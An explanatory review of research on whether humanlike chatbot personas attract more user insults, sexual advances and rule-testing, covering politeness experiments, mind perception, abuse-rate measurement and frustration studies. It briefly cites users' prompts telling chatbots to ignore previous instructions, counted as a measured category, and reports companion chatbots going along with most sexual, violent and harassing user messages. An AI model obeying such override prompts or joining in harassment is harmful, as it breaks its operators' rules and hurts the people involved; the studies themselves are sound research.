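# Do more humanlike chatbots draw more abuse, sexual advances and rule-testing from users?

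## Why people treat chatbots socially, and three predictions about humanness

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with people in ordinary language. Early chatbots, starting with ELIZA in the 1960s, followed scripts and kept to narrow topics. Current ones run on large language models, which learn to produce fluent text from huge amounts of writing, and companies deploy them as customer-service agents, general assistants and companions. Whoever deploys a chatbot has to choose its persona, which is the assistant's designed character, including its name, manner, stated identity and limits. Personas range from machinelike to humanlike, and the more humanlike ones have features such as a first name, a face and a sympathetic tone.

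Some users insult chatbots, proposition them and try to trick them into breaking their rules, which they would rarely do to a shop assistant. A more humanlike persona might make this better or worse, and psychology offers respectable reasons to expect either.

### What counts as boundary testing

Boundary testing covers verbal abuse, sexual advances and adversarial probing. Verbal abuse means insults, slurs, threats or demeaning language aimed at the chatbot, such as "you're useless, you stupid bot". Swearing about something else, as in "this damn form won't load", does not count. A sexual advance is flirtation, a sexual remark or a sexual request aimed at the chatbot, such as asking a banking assistant what it is wearing. Adversarial probing is a deliberate attempt to make a chatbot contradict itself, drop its persona or break its rules, as when a pupil tells a homework helper to pretend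 its instructions no longer apply. Sincerely asking "am I talking to a person?" is not probing, but it may be if the user already knows the answer.

People insult chatbots, make sexual advances to them and test their rules for various reasons. Someone who insults a chatbot may be angry, while someone who tests its rules may be bored, curious or paid to look for security flaws. So there is no reason to assume that humanness affects all three behaviours in the same direction.

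"More human" can describe a chatbot's design or how users judge it. A humanlike cue is a design feature that suggests a person, such as a name, face, voice or emotional phrase. Perceived humanness is how human a user judges the chatbot to be. Designers control the cues but can only try to influence the judgement, which can differ even when the cues are the same. In *Media Inequality in Conversation*, Shechtman and Horowitz gave people the same scripted replies and found that they behaved differently depending on whether they were told a person or a computer was writing them.

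### Politeness to a computer

The best-known explanation for why people are civil to machines is the media equation, the thesis that people apply social rules to computers much as they do to people. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, summarized it as "media equal real life" and held that it applies to everyone, including experts. Their prototype experiment is based on the fact that people judge a teacher's teaching more kindly when the teacher asks them about it than when a stranger does.

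Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether the same holds when the teacher is a computer. They recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates, all experienced computer users. In a tutoring session, a text-only computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the student rated how much they already knew about each. The experimenter said that the computer would pick facts to suit the student, but everyone got the same 20. The students then took a 12-question multiple-choice test. In the scoring session that followed, the computer told every student that they had got eight right and displayed praise for its own tutoring after each question. The self-praise was meant to make clear what a polite answer would be.

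The students then rated the computer's performance on 21 items, such as "friendly", "competent" and "fair". Ten answered on the machine that had taught them, ten on an identical machine in another room, and ten on paper. Those who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, against 4.5 from those who had changed rooms. Their answers were also more alike, as one would expect from people telling white lies. A second study with 30 participants found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

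People were polite to the text version even though the experimenters had removed every humanlike cue they could. The program had no face or voice, never used the word "I" and never mentioned an emotion.

Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, explained such results as the mindless use of social rules. In this idea, taken from the psychologist Ellen Langer, a few familiar cues set off a familiar social routine without the person considering whether it fits. Reeves and Nass had added an evolutionary explanation, in which human brains developed in a world where anything that acted socially really was a person. They distinguished this from anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. Their participants knew that computers have no feelings but were polite to them anyway. On this account, people can override the response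 by thinking, but doing so takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or distracted.

If that is right, people should automatically follow the rule against cruelty with computers, along with the rule about politeness. But the politeness result has not held up well. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants and found no difference. The rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or the other one. The extra uniformity disappeared too. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had also failed to replicate the result in a looser test with robots.

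Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially to technology while it is new and stop once they are used to it. But participants today may assume that all computers share data through the cloud, a possibility Heyselaar raises, and so might have been polite in both rooms. Both new averages fit this explanation, since they are close to the original polite score and well above the original frank one, although comparing scores across thirty years and two countries is shaky. Under either explanation, the claim that everyone always responds socially to technology, and does so automatically, looks too strong. The experiment is also weaker evidence about chatbots than about plain desktops, since a chatbot that has a name and asks about your day supplies the cues that the original design removed.

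### Minds that think and minds that feel

The media equation doesn't require any belief about the machine, whereas a second line of work starts from mind attribution, the degree to which someone believes an agent can think and feel. The important finding is that people attribute thinking and feeling separately.

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time. The characters included a baby, a frog, a family dog, an adult woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey asked about one of 18 mental capacities, such as feeling pain, or one of six personal judgements. Two dimensions, experience and agency, accounted for nearly all the variation in how people rated the characters' mental capacities. Experience includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and embarrassment. Agency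 includes self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought. God scored high on agency and low on experience.

Experience and agency correlated with different moral attitudes. How painful people thought it would be to harm a character correlated at 0.85 with experience and only 0.26 with agency. How much a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience. With only 13 characters, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the differences are large. They imply that users can blame a chatbot that seems clever but unfeeling without pitying it.

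The online setting can also loosen ordinary social restraint, an effect called disinhibition. *The Online Disinhibition Effect* (Suler, 2004) describes how this happens between people on the internet. It can be benign, as when people confide in strangers or go out of their way to help them, or toxic, producing rudeness, hatred and threats. Suler named six contributing factors, and *The Online Disinhibition Effect, 20 Years Later* (Suler, 2016) reports expanding the list to eight. Several of the original six carry over easily to chatbots. Users are often anonymous, or feel so. Nobody can see them, and they see no frown or shake of the head. The exchange can feel like a game whose rules don't apply to everyday life, and the chatbot has no status to respect. Delay between messages, another of the six, hardly applies to a program that answers in seconds.

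All of this concerned people interacting with other people. A chatbot user has no person at the other end, and so has one less reason to hold back. Suler argued that someone who is aggressive online and gentle offline has two sides, neither truer than the other. By the same reasoning, abusing a chatbot does not necessarily show what someone is really like.

### Can a designer change how human a chatbot seems?

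More humanlike chatbots do draw more abuse, sexual advances and rule-testing from users, though not much more. The best evidence comes from *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), which reports two studies. Participants chatted in their own language with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for about four minutes on harmless subjects such as food. They knew they were talking to an AI.

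In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries described in their own words what makes a chatbot seem human. Of these, 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% the chatbot's grasp of their point of view and 22.5% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Yet 75% rated the chatbot as conscious when a survey item used the word, which is a reason to be wary of such items.

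The second study, the experiment, had 2,400 participants, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. It independently varied the chatbot's design characteristics and its conversational sociability. In the humanlike design, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name ("Alex" in English), wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. In the machinelike design, it had a robot emoji and a fast, even, neutral delivery. The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version stuck to facts and the task.

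On a five-point scale from completely machine-like to completely humanlike, the version with both design characteristics and sociability scored 0.386 points higher than the version with neither (95% confidence interval 0.251 to 0.522). Design characteristics alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181. These sum to 0.385, almost exactly the combined effect, so neither feature seems to strengthen or weaken the effect of the other.

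The full package of humanlike design raised the average humanlike rating by 0.386. The gap between two groups of countries in the first study was nearly twice as large: users in Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil gave an average rating of 3.98, and users in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea gave 3.29. The package had a clear effect in Brazil, Germany and the United States and no significant effect in Egypt, India or Japan, though with about 100 people per version in each country, the study could easily have missed modest effects. The comparison was also conservative because all four versions ran on the same model, which was already sociable.

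Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change, while ratings of the other seven items, including feelings, warmth and empathy, rose. Intelligence ratings may have had little room to rise, since 90% of users in the first study already rated the chatbot as intelligent. In Gray and colleagues' terms, perceived experience rose partially and perceived agency changed little, which seems promising for a designer who wants users to sympathize with the chatbot. The pattern doesn't fit perfectly, because Gray and colleagues found that consciousness belongs with experience, yet consciousness ratings did not rise.

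These effects may also change over time. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a near-replication of a 2019 experiment, found that a conversational, human tone in a brand's chatbot still increased social presence (the sense of dealing with somebody), but the effects were generally smaller than in the original experiment.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that people sent more messages to the most humanlike version. They did not measure abuse, but conversation length matters when counting it because a longer conversation gives users more chances to insult the chatbot.

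### Three predictions

One prediction is that a more humanlike chatbot should get gentler treatment, because people carry norms against hurting others into conversations with anything that seems able to suffer. A mild form of this has some support. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Tey and colleagues in which 1,261 participants in all worked with the same GPT-4 model. Those who believed their partner was an AI used more demanding language than those who believed it was a human called Alex. However, a deployed assistant should not pass itself off as a person, so a persona designer can create only a much weaker contrast than the one in these experiments.

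Lazebnik, Zalmanson and Mokryn (2025), in *Mind your manners*, come closer to the designer's situation. They gave 1,684 people text tasks with a conversational AI that had no icon, a robot icon or a human face. Participants became less polite as they went on, and did so faster than people in a comparison set of human conversations, but they stayed polite longer when the AI had a human face. This is encouraging, but people can stop saying "please" without becoming abusive, so a humanlike cue could easily affect politeness without affecting abuse.

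A drop in actual insults and advances among users randomly assigned to a more humanlike chatbot would support the protection prediction. The users who treat the chatbot more gently should also be the ones who attribute more feeling to it, and the drop should persist even when the chatbot makes mistakes.

*Humanness provokes.* An insult is only worth making if the target could mind it, and an advance only if the target could respond, so humanlike cues may make a chatbot a target for boundary testing. The capacity to feel that makes a decent user hold back also makes a taunt satisfying to someone who wants to hurt. Abuse could peak at a middle level of humanness, where a chatbot is human enough to be worth insulting but not human enough to be wronged. *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners* (De Angeli and Brahnam, 2008) suggests that users do treat talking computers as something between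 an object and a person. If abuse does peak in the middle, an experiment that compares only two levels of humanness could find either more or less abuse at the higher level, depending on which two it compares.

Evidence for provocation would be more boundary testing of the humanlike version, even when it works perfectly. Remarks about the chatbot's name, looks or supposed feelings would also support the prediction, but complaints about wrong answers would not.

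*Humanness matters mainly through expectations.* On this view, humanlike cues lead users to expect human understanding, so a humanlike chatbot that misses the point three times in a row is more infuriating than a plain one. Brendel and colleagues have studied this route from frustration to aggression toward chatbots. If this view is right, humanlike and plain personas should draw similar amounts of abuse while the chatbot performs well, but the humanlike one should draw more once it fails.

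The 2025 experiment gives mixed evidence on this prediction. Japanese participants who met the humanlike design without the sociable manner trusted the chatbot less and were less inclined to use it again. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that familiarity with humanlike machines may have raised these participants' expectations, but this is an after-the-fact interpretation based on small groups. Across the whole sample, humanlike design did not make the chatbot seem more competent, which counts against the prediction if it is about expectations of competence. The prediction would be more plausible if users come to expect social qualities, such as understanding or a proper apology. The experiment also did not include a chatbot that was deliberately made to fail.

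The three mechanisms can also operate at once in different people. If a human face makes most users a little kinder but gives a few of them a target, total insults can rise even as the typical user becomes more polite.

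## How often users do it, and how to count it

Published estimates of how much abuse chatbots receive range from under 1% to about 30%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers count. Some count words, while others count messages, conversations or users. Some include all swearing, and others include only abuse aimed at the chatbot.

### Words, messages, conversations or users

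Suppose that users send persona A 10 messages per conversation, each with a 1% chance of being abusive, and send the chattier persona B 20 messages per conversation, each with a 0.8% chance. If the messages are independent of each other, 9.6% of A's conversations will contain some abuse (1 − 0.99¹⁰), compared with 14.8% of B's (1 − 0.992²⁰), even though each message to B is less likely to be abusive.

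| Per 100 conversations | Persona A | Persona B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from users | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Abusive messages, on average | 10 | 16 |
| Share of messages that are abusive | 1% | 0.8% |
| Share of conversations with any abuse | 9.6% | 14.8% |

So B looks better per message but worse per conversation. The per-message rate is the better starting point for finding out whether B's manner makes people more civil, while anyone hiring staff to review abusive conversations needs the per-conversation rate. The example is plausible because people in the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot.

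Counting abusive users can reverse the ranking again. Suppose each persona has a hundred conversations, each with a different person. If A's ten abusive messages come from ten people and B's sixteen come from two, then 10% of A's users are abusive, compared with 2% of B's.

Abusive messages do cluster like this. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models, containing about 1.5 million user messages. The odds that a message matched their list of hostile phrases were about 27 times higher if the same user's previous message had too. The independence assumption is therefore wrong in practice, so for a given per-message rate the formula above overstates how many conversations contain abuse.

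Per-message rates can also mislead, because the rate changes as a conversation goes on. Among conversations that lasted at least twelve user messages, Zeng and colleagues found angry language, such as insults and threats, in 0.53% of second messages and 1.25% of twelfth messages. (These are raw matches, many of them false alarms.) If a persona keeps people talking longer, more of its messages come from late in conversations, so its per-message rate can rise even if it provokes nobody. Comparing the same stretch of each conversation, such as the first ten messages, removes most of this effect.

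Attempts to pressure the model or override its rules, by contrast, were most common in opening messages, at 1.14%, and fell to 0.53% of second messages, as one would expect if people arrive with a prepared trick. Many of the tricks were copied. The patterns used to detect attempts to override a model's rules matched 6,403 messages but only 2,199 different texts, and a single template accounted for 191 of the matches. A count of messages therefore partly measures how widely a few popular prompts have spread.

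### Swearing at a chatbot and swearing near it

Searching for keywords is the easiest way to find abuse, but it wrongly counts people who swear for emphasis and misses people who insult the chatbot without swearing.

Zeng and colleagues measured the first kind of error. Their list covered eight categories, including profanity, insults, threats and attempts to override the model's rules. They had an AI model judge a sample of the matches. A match counted as correct only if the user was speaking in their own voice, addressing the assistant, and doing what the category described. Quotations, fiction, code and translation requests did not count.

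The AI confirmed only 11.5% of the profanity matches, compared with 30% for insults, 49% for threats and 82% for rule-override attempts. The rate for rule-override attempts is presumably high because people have few innocent reasons to tell a chatbot to ignore its previous instructions. One of the researchers rechecked a set of profanity matches without seeing the AI's verdicts and agreed with about 91% of them. So most of the messages found by searching chat logs for swear words may not be abusive.

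The conversations came with labels from OpenAI's moderation classifier, software trained on labelled examples to detect content such as harassment, hate, sex and violence. These labels don't reliably identify abuse of the assistant, because the classifier scores how toxic a message is regardless of whom it is aimed at. Among messages that the classifier flagged for harassment or hate and the phrase list missed, 8.1% were aimed at the assistant. Most of the others asked the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke.

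At least one of the two methods flagged 4.96% of user messages. When Zeng and colleagues left out the classifier's flags for sex, violence and self-harm and corrected the rest for false alarms, the rate fell to 0.90%. That figure is closer to a rate of boundary testing as a whole than of verbal abuse, because the largest categories after correction were attempts to override rules (0.35% of messages) and pressure for explicit sexual content (0.32%).

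The true rate could be higher than 0.90%. A human check of 29 messages that neither method had flagged turned up four missed cases. That sample is far too small for a reliable estimate, but if the same proportion held across all unflagged messages, the missed cases would easily outnumber those in the 0.90%.

The remaining option is to have people read the messages. For *ConvAbuse*, Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021) recruited eight gender studies students to label 6,837 user messages to three older chatbots. At least three students labelled each message, and they could see the exchange that led up to it. The scale ran from +1 (not abusive) through 0 (unclear) to −3 (strongly abusive).

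The students agreed fairly well on whether a message was abusive, scoring 0.69 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They agreed less on how severe the abuse was (0.46) and hardly at all on whether it was explicit or implicit (0.26). Some read "wtf" as abuse and others as surprise. The rate also depends on how their labels are combined, since 20% of all labels were "abusive" but 27% of messages had at least one "abusive" label. All eight students were young and had the same training, so a more varied group might well disagree more.

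According to the students, 92% of the abuse was aimed at the chatbot itself. The false alarms in the newer logs are compatible with this figure because the two groups of chatbots could do different things. Users could do little with the older chatbots except talk to them. Language models also write erotica, translate insults and draft angry letters, so a filthy message is often just a request for that kind of work. Keyword counts are therefore much less acceptable now than they were for the older systems.

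### Rates from older chatbots

Early data come from conversations with Jabberwacky, a chatbot that won the 2005 Loebner Prize for humanlike conversation. De Angeli and Brahnam analysed the words in these conversations and found that 10% of the word stems (words stripped of their endings) were abusive and about 11% of the sample dealt with hard-core sex. Tysome, reporting the research in *Times Higher Education*, gave the second figure as a share of conversations and added that Jabberwacky was programmed to avoid sexual terms, so users presumably raised the subject. Users also kept trying to establish which speaker was human and how clever the chatbot was.

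The highest estimate of abuse, about 30%, comes from a blog post by Steve Worswick, the developer of a chatbot called Mitsuku. Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, cite his figure next to their own of about 5%. They searched 600,000 conversations with customers in the United States by keyword to find examples of abuse for a comparison of chatbots' replies. Most of what they found was sexually explicit.

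Researchers repeating these figures have blurred what was counted and in what units. Cercas Curry and Rieser give the level of abuse toward Jabberwacky as 11%, which is De Angeli and Brahnam's figure for sex talk. Their own 5% is a share of "the corpus", which could mean conversations or messages. By 2021, Cercas Curry and colleagues were describing the range as 5–30% of user utterances, or messages. Anyone who plans for abuse in 30% of messages is relying on a developer's blog post whose figure may use a different unit.

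The figures for the three chatbots in the 2021 dataset have clearer units, but they need careful reading for another reason. Alana v2 was a voice-based social chatbot that a university team entered in Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, and 27.2% of the labels on users' messages to it marked them as abusive. The share was 21.2% for an online version of ELIZA, which imitates a psychotherapist, and 6.7% for CarbonBot, which tried to sell carbon offsets to air travellers on Facebook Messenger.

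The first two figures are poor estimates of how common abuse was. To get enough examples to study, the researchers sampled conversations from those two chatbots according to how many of their sentences contained terms from lists of profanities and hate speech. They labelled all of CarbonBot's conversations because there were so few, so 6.7% is the only one of the three figures that estimates prevalence.

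### Rates from language models

Zeng and colleagues' 0.90% comes from much larger logs, but these have two drawbacks for someone deploying an assistant today. They date from April to August 2023, when models were far weaker, and they come mainly from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, so many visitors came to test what the models would do.

The most prominent numbers for newer models come from a marketing study that the analytics company Searchable released in November 2026. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026) reports that the study covered eight million voluntarily shared messages that users sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from September 2025 to September 2026. Searchable's heads of content and digital PR supplied the commentary. People who share their chat logs may not behave like other users, and a company seeking press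 coverage has a reason to prefer a striking number.

*Don't get irrit-AI-ted* (Cawley, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar, reports the headline result that a third of American chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), from the Washington state radio station NEWStalk 870, quotes the company's more exact figures: 33% had done so in the past year, and 19.1 of every 10,000 words that Americans sent were derogatory.

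The figures of a third of users and 19 words in 10,000 are compatible, because counting users over a long period makes rare behaviour look common. A user who has 100 conversations a year, with a 0.4% chance of insulting the chatbot in each, has a 33% chance of doing it at least once. Surveys can produce even higher figures. In one described in TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, nearly 70% of users admitted to having sworn at a chatbot out of frustration, but the question covered any time in the past and respondents decided for themselves what counted.

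A bigger weakness of the word count is that it would include swearing that isn't aimed at the chatbot. NEWStalk 870 describes the metric as the number of swear words or slurs per 10,000 words. If only 11.5% of Searchable's derogatory words were aimed at the chatbot, as with the profanity matches in the 2023 logs, the published figure of 19.1 would fall to about 2. This shows roughly how far off the figure could be, but the two counts differ too much for it to be a proper estimate.

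According to the Taiwanese report *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026), Searchable also found that 52% of hostile messages came just after an error, an ignored instruction or a misunderstanding. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture. This suggests that much of the abuse is frustration with bad answers, which changing the chatbot's name or face wouldn't fix.

The 52% alone can't show how strongly errors provoke people, because that also depends on how often errors happen. If chatbots made mistakes in half of all their replies, the 52% would not be evidence that mistakes provoke hostility. They almost certainly make fewer than that, so mistakes probably do provoke people. Another 40% of hostile messages had some other trigger or none.

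Searchable also found that 31% of complaints containing swearing ended in a solution, compared with 41% of calm ones. This could mean that rudeness backfires, as 24 Канал concludes, or equally that people swear more when the chatbot can't solve their problem.

### Who does it

Users differ widely, which an overall average doesn't show. *Searchable* reports that men used 33% more derogatory language than women, and that users aged 35 to 44 swore more than those aged 18 to 24. These are group averages from volunteers, and they don't show whether the same people are abusive elsewhere.

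Strait, Contreras and Duarte Vela (2018), in *Verbal Disinhibition towards Robots is Associated with General Antisociality*, compared the other tweets of 40 people who had tweeted at Bina48 or Sophia, two humanlike robots with their own Twitter accounts. Half of these people had been abusive to the robot and half had not. For each person, they collected the 25 tweets before the one to the robot and the 25 after it, 2,000 in all, and coded each as abusive or not. They defined abuse as dehumanizing content, including sexual objectification, racism, threats and calling the robot stupid.

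The people who had abused a robot were abusive in 15% of their surrounding tweets, compared with 3% for the others, which counts against the idea that talking machines bring out cruelty in everyone. The rate varied widely within the abusive group (the standard deviation was as large as the average), so some members were probably civil most of the time.

Strait and colleagues point out that the abusers may have hostile personalities, or may have been in a bad mood that week and taken it out on everyone, including the robot. Fifty neighbouring tweets aren't enough to tell which. The difference matters in practice because a bad mood is more likely than a hostile personality to pass or respond to a better answer. The study also included only 40 people, and a public tweet at a famous robot has an audience, unlike a private chat with a bank's assistant.

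But abuse isn't always confined to a small minority. Strait and colleagues cite a classroom deployment in which nearly 40% of students were abusive toward a virtual character, often in sexual terms, even though the session was supervised. If a few hostile people do account for most of the abuse in some settings, the total will depend heavily on whether those people take part, and changing the chatbot's persona could have almost no effect on it.

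### Why rates from different chatbots can't settle the question

Alana, which had a female name and voice, had an abuse rate of 27.2%, compared with 6.7% for CarbonBot, which had no gender markers. Any of several other differences could produce a gap without humanness playing a part. The researchers selected Alana's conversations partly for their bad language. Alana's users spoke to it and wanted a chat, while CarbonBot's users typed and were dealing with a sales pitch. The two sets of logs also come from different years.

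Different models can have different audiences even when the website and the counting method are the same, so a gap in their harassment rates may not reflect how provoking the models were. In the Chatbot Arena logs, the share of conversations in which the classifier flagged the user for harassment or hate ran from 0.54% for claude-1 to 7.21% for fastchat-t5-3b. Zeng and colleagues also measured the rates for opening messages, which users write before the model has replied, and these varied even more, from 0.20% to 7.03%. The rates for messages that followed a reply varied much less, from 0.34% to 2.26%.

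Most of the difference between models, then, came from who was using them and what they had come to do. Repeated prompts exaggerate the gap in opening messages, but it was still about fifteenfold after the researchers removed duplicates. Some visitors could also choose their model and may have tailored their first message to it. The logs don't separate them from visitors comparing anonymous models.

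A persona can affect who uses a chatbot. If a company advertises its assistant with a flirtatious picture, more people may arrive wanting to flirt, which is different from the persona making the same user behave worse. Comparing two products' logs mixes these effects with each other and with any difference in how often the products make mistakes.

Researchers can isolate the effect of humanlike design on users' behaviour by randomly assigning them to a more or less humanlike version of the same chatbot and counting the abuse each version receives. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared such versions but did not count abuse, so their results don't show whether more humanlike chatbots draw more of it.

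## Does a more humanlike chatbot get more abuse?

The closest thing to a direct test found no extra abuse of a humanlike chatbot that worked properly. The same researchers found that when the chatbot kept making mistakes, its humanness frustrated users in one way, kept them happier in another, and made their insults milder. The studies that link humanness to more abuse are observational, and their findings have other good explanations.

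### When Cleverbot seemed more human

Most of the evidence that humanlike chatbots attract more abuse comes from Cleverbot, a public web chatbot. In a 2021 study of 283 Cleverbot conversations, users directed more verbal aggression and more sexual comments at the chatbot when it behaved in a more humanlike way. The study was observational, and the researchers cautioned against concluding that the humanlike behavior caused the abuse.

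That caution matters more than usual here because everyone was talking to the same chatbot. It didn't have a human name in some conversations and a robotic one in others, so any difference in how human it seemed had to come from the conversations themselves, and users wrote half of each conversation.

Abusive users may get replies that sound more human. Cleverbot reuses what people have typed to it before, so an insult may well get a retort that a real person once wrote, while a careful question gets a non sequitur. Transcripts with more abuse would then also show a more humanlike chatbot, even if the humanlike replies had not provoked any of the abuse.

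Some evidence suggests this can happen with language models too. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models play users with different characters. A sceptical, challenging user drew slightly more first-person pronouns from GPT-4o, and a user seeking support drew slightly more relationship-building. Being sceptical is not the same as being abusive. Still, *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) concludes that what users experience as an AI's personality depends heavily on how they frame the conversation.

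Companion chatbots show the effect more vividly. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) used a moderation classifier to find the first extreme message in each dialogue, and it usually came from the user. The chatbots played along with roughly 60–70% of sexual and violent messages and about 45% of harassing ones, and rarely refused. A chatbot that flirts back or returns a threat can easily seem more human than one that changes the subject. The study didn't compare more and less humanlike chatbots, so it supports this reading of the Cleverbot result only indirectly.

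A third factor could also be responsible. Someone who enjoys provoking Cleverbot may stay longer, type more and try more topics, which gives it more chances to say something lifelike and the user more chances to be rude.

A correlation across whole conversations could arise because humanness provokes abuse or because abuse draws out lifelike replies. The order of the messages would help to separate these explanations. Lifelike replies should tend to come before the first insult if humanness provokes abuse, and after it if abuse draws them out.

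### Swearing to a chatbot about other people

Park, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of offensive language in human-artificial intelligence chatbot interaction*, surveyed 645 people and found that those who perceived chatbots as more humanlike were more likely to use offensive words with them. But the words were about acquaintances the users disliked, racial and ethnic groups, and political parties rather than the chatbots themselves, so the finding does not clearly support the Cleverbot result.

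The result may even reflect a friendly relationship with the chatbot. People complain about a colleague to someone who seems likely to understand, and a humanlike chatbot may seem more likely to understand than a search box. A company might still not want users to type ethnic slurs to its assistant, but this is a different problem from users insulting the assistant. The survey also can't show whether people confide in a chatbot because it seems human, or whether confiding in it may make it seem more human.

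In 2015 Hill, Ford and Farreras found more profanity in people's online conversations with a chatbot than in online conversations between people. This seems to conflict with the Cleverbot result, because the human partners received less profanity. But a human partner can take offence, answer back or end the friendship, and changing a chatbot's name doesn't enable it to do any of these. People also have different reasons for messaging a friend and for trying out a chatbot. If both results are right, they would fit the idea that abuse peaks at a middle level of humanness, but two observational studies are weak evidence for it.

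### People who see a mind in the machine

*Mindless Robots get Bullied* (Keijsers and Bartneck, 2018) separated how humanlike a virtual robot looks from how much of a mind people see in it. The experiment varied the robot's humanlike features and gave some participants a task meant to make them feel powerful, then measured how much participants verbally abused the robot and how much mind they attributed to it.

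Participants who attributed less mind to the robot gave more aggressive responses. The robot's humanlike features did not by themselves predict aggression. The exception to the general pattern was that participants primed to feel powerful abused the less humanlike robot significantly less. This was surprising because research on people has found that feeling powerful makes it easier to overlook what others think and feel.

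The link between mind attribution and gentleness is consistent with the prediction that humanness protects, but doesn't establish it, because the experimenters randomly assigned only the robot's features and the prime, not how much mind participants saw. Kind people may both see minds more readily and insult less, in which case persuading an unkind person that the robot has a mind might change nothing. Insulting the robot could also lead people to see less of a mind in it. Psychologists who study dehumanization, the denial of human qualities to others, have found that people tend to play down the minds of those they hurt, which lets them keep thinking well of themselves.

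A later experiment by the same research group, with 217 participants, suggests that the link can reverse. Participants played a learning game with a robot and could restrict its energy supply when it answered wrongly. Ordinarily, those who saw more mind in the robot punished it less. But among participants who had first watched a video that ended with warnings about robots taking people's jobs and about unrestricted AI development, those who saw more mind punished it more. Restricting a robot's energy in a game is very different from insulting a chatbot, but the result is a reason to doubt that seeing a mind always makes people gentler, since a capable mind can also look like a rival.

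### A chatbot that works and one that keeps failing

Two online experiments by Brendel and colleagues (2023) come closest to answering the question directly. In the first, 175 people used either a humanlike or a non-humanlike chatbot, neither of which made any errors. People who used the humanlike version were no more frustrated or aggressive. Because the sample was small and the behaviour was rare, this result is evidence against a large increase, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one.

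In the second experiment, 201 people used chatbots that made a series of errors. Frustration with the errors drove aggression, and impulsive people were more likely to turn aggressive once frustrated. Brendel and colleagues then traced three pathways from perceived humanness to aggression.

When a chatbot gets a request wrong, seeming more human directly increases the user's frustration, as the expectations prediction implies.

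In a second pathway, people who found the chatbot more human were more satisfied with the service, and the more satisfied they were, the less frustrated they became. Both effects can happen in the same person, who might like the friendly manner but resent the mistakes more because of it.

Perceived humanness increases frustration directly but also reduces it by increasing satisfaction, so finding the direct increase doesn't settle whether humanness frustrates people overall. That depends on the sizes of the two effects. As an invented example, suppose each extra point of perceived humanness adds 0.3 points of frustration directly and 0.5 points of satisfaction, and each point of satisfaction removes 0.4 points of frustration. The satisfaction pathway then removes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points of frustration, which leaves a net increase of 0.1. If each point of satisfaction removed 0.8 points instead,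 there would be a net decrease of 0.1.

In the remaining pathway, frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with a more humanlike chatbot. Someone might write "this is useless, are you even reading what I type?" instead of the obscenity they would have sent a plainer one. The old rules about how to speak to people seem to restrain the wording somewhat here, without preventing the outburst.

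*F*** You!* (Riquel, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) appears to be an earlier report of the same 201-person experiment, so the two papers should not count as independent confirmation of each other. Both report that humanlike design increased frustration directly but also reduced dissatisfaction, a source of frustration. The earlier paper also found that impulsive users tended to insult the chatbot severely when it made an error.

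The evidence for the pathways is also weaker than the evidence from comparing the two designs, because experimenters can randomly assign people to a design but not to a level of perceived humanness, satisfaction or frustration. A participant in a good mood may find the chatbot more human, the service more satisfying and the errors less annoying. Differences in mood could therefore produce the same correlations as the satisfaction pathway. The most reliable test of that pathway would be to change satisfaction separately, for instance by compensating some users for the errors.

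A subtler problem with the finding about milder words is that the share of frustrated users who use obscenities can fall without anyone becoming more restrained. Suppose ten people lose their temper with a plain chatbot and five of them use obscenities. If a humanlike version annoys ten more people, all of whom complain mildly, the share falls from 50% to 25%. Counting severe insults among all users would avoid this, since there would be five with either chatbot.

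### Angry customers and inflated expectations

Users may also be angry before the chatbot has done anything. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) studied such customers in one large set of company records and four experiments. It measured satisfaction and attitudes to the company rather than abuse, so its results are evidence about feelings that may contribute to aggression more than about aggression itself.

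The records covered 461,689 sessions with a mobile phone company's chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Since every customer met the same chatbot, Crolic and colleagues used how often a customer typed its name as a sign of treating it like a person. They estimated anger from the customer's choice of words. Customers had rated only about 7.5% of the sessions, so the researchers used a statistical model to try to correct for who chose to leave a rating. Angry customers who used the name more often tended to be less satisfied, but there was no clear link among customers who showed no anger.

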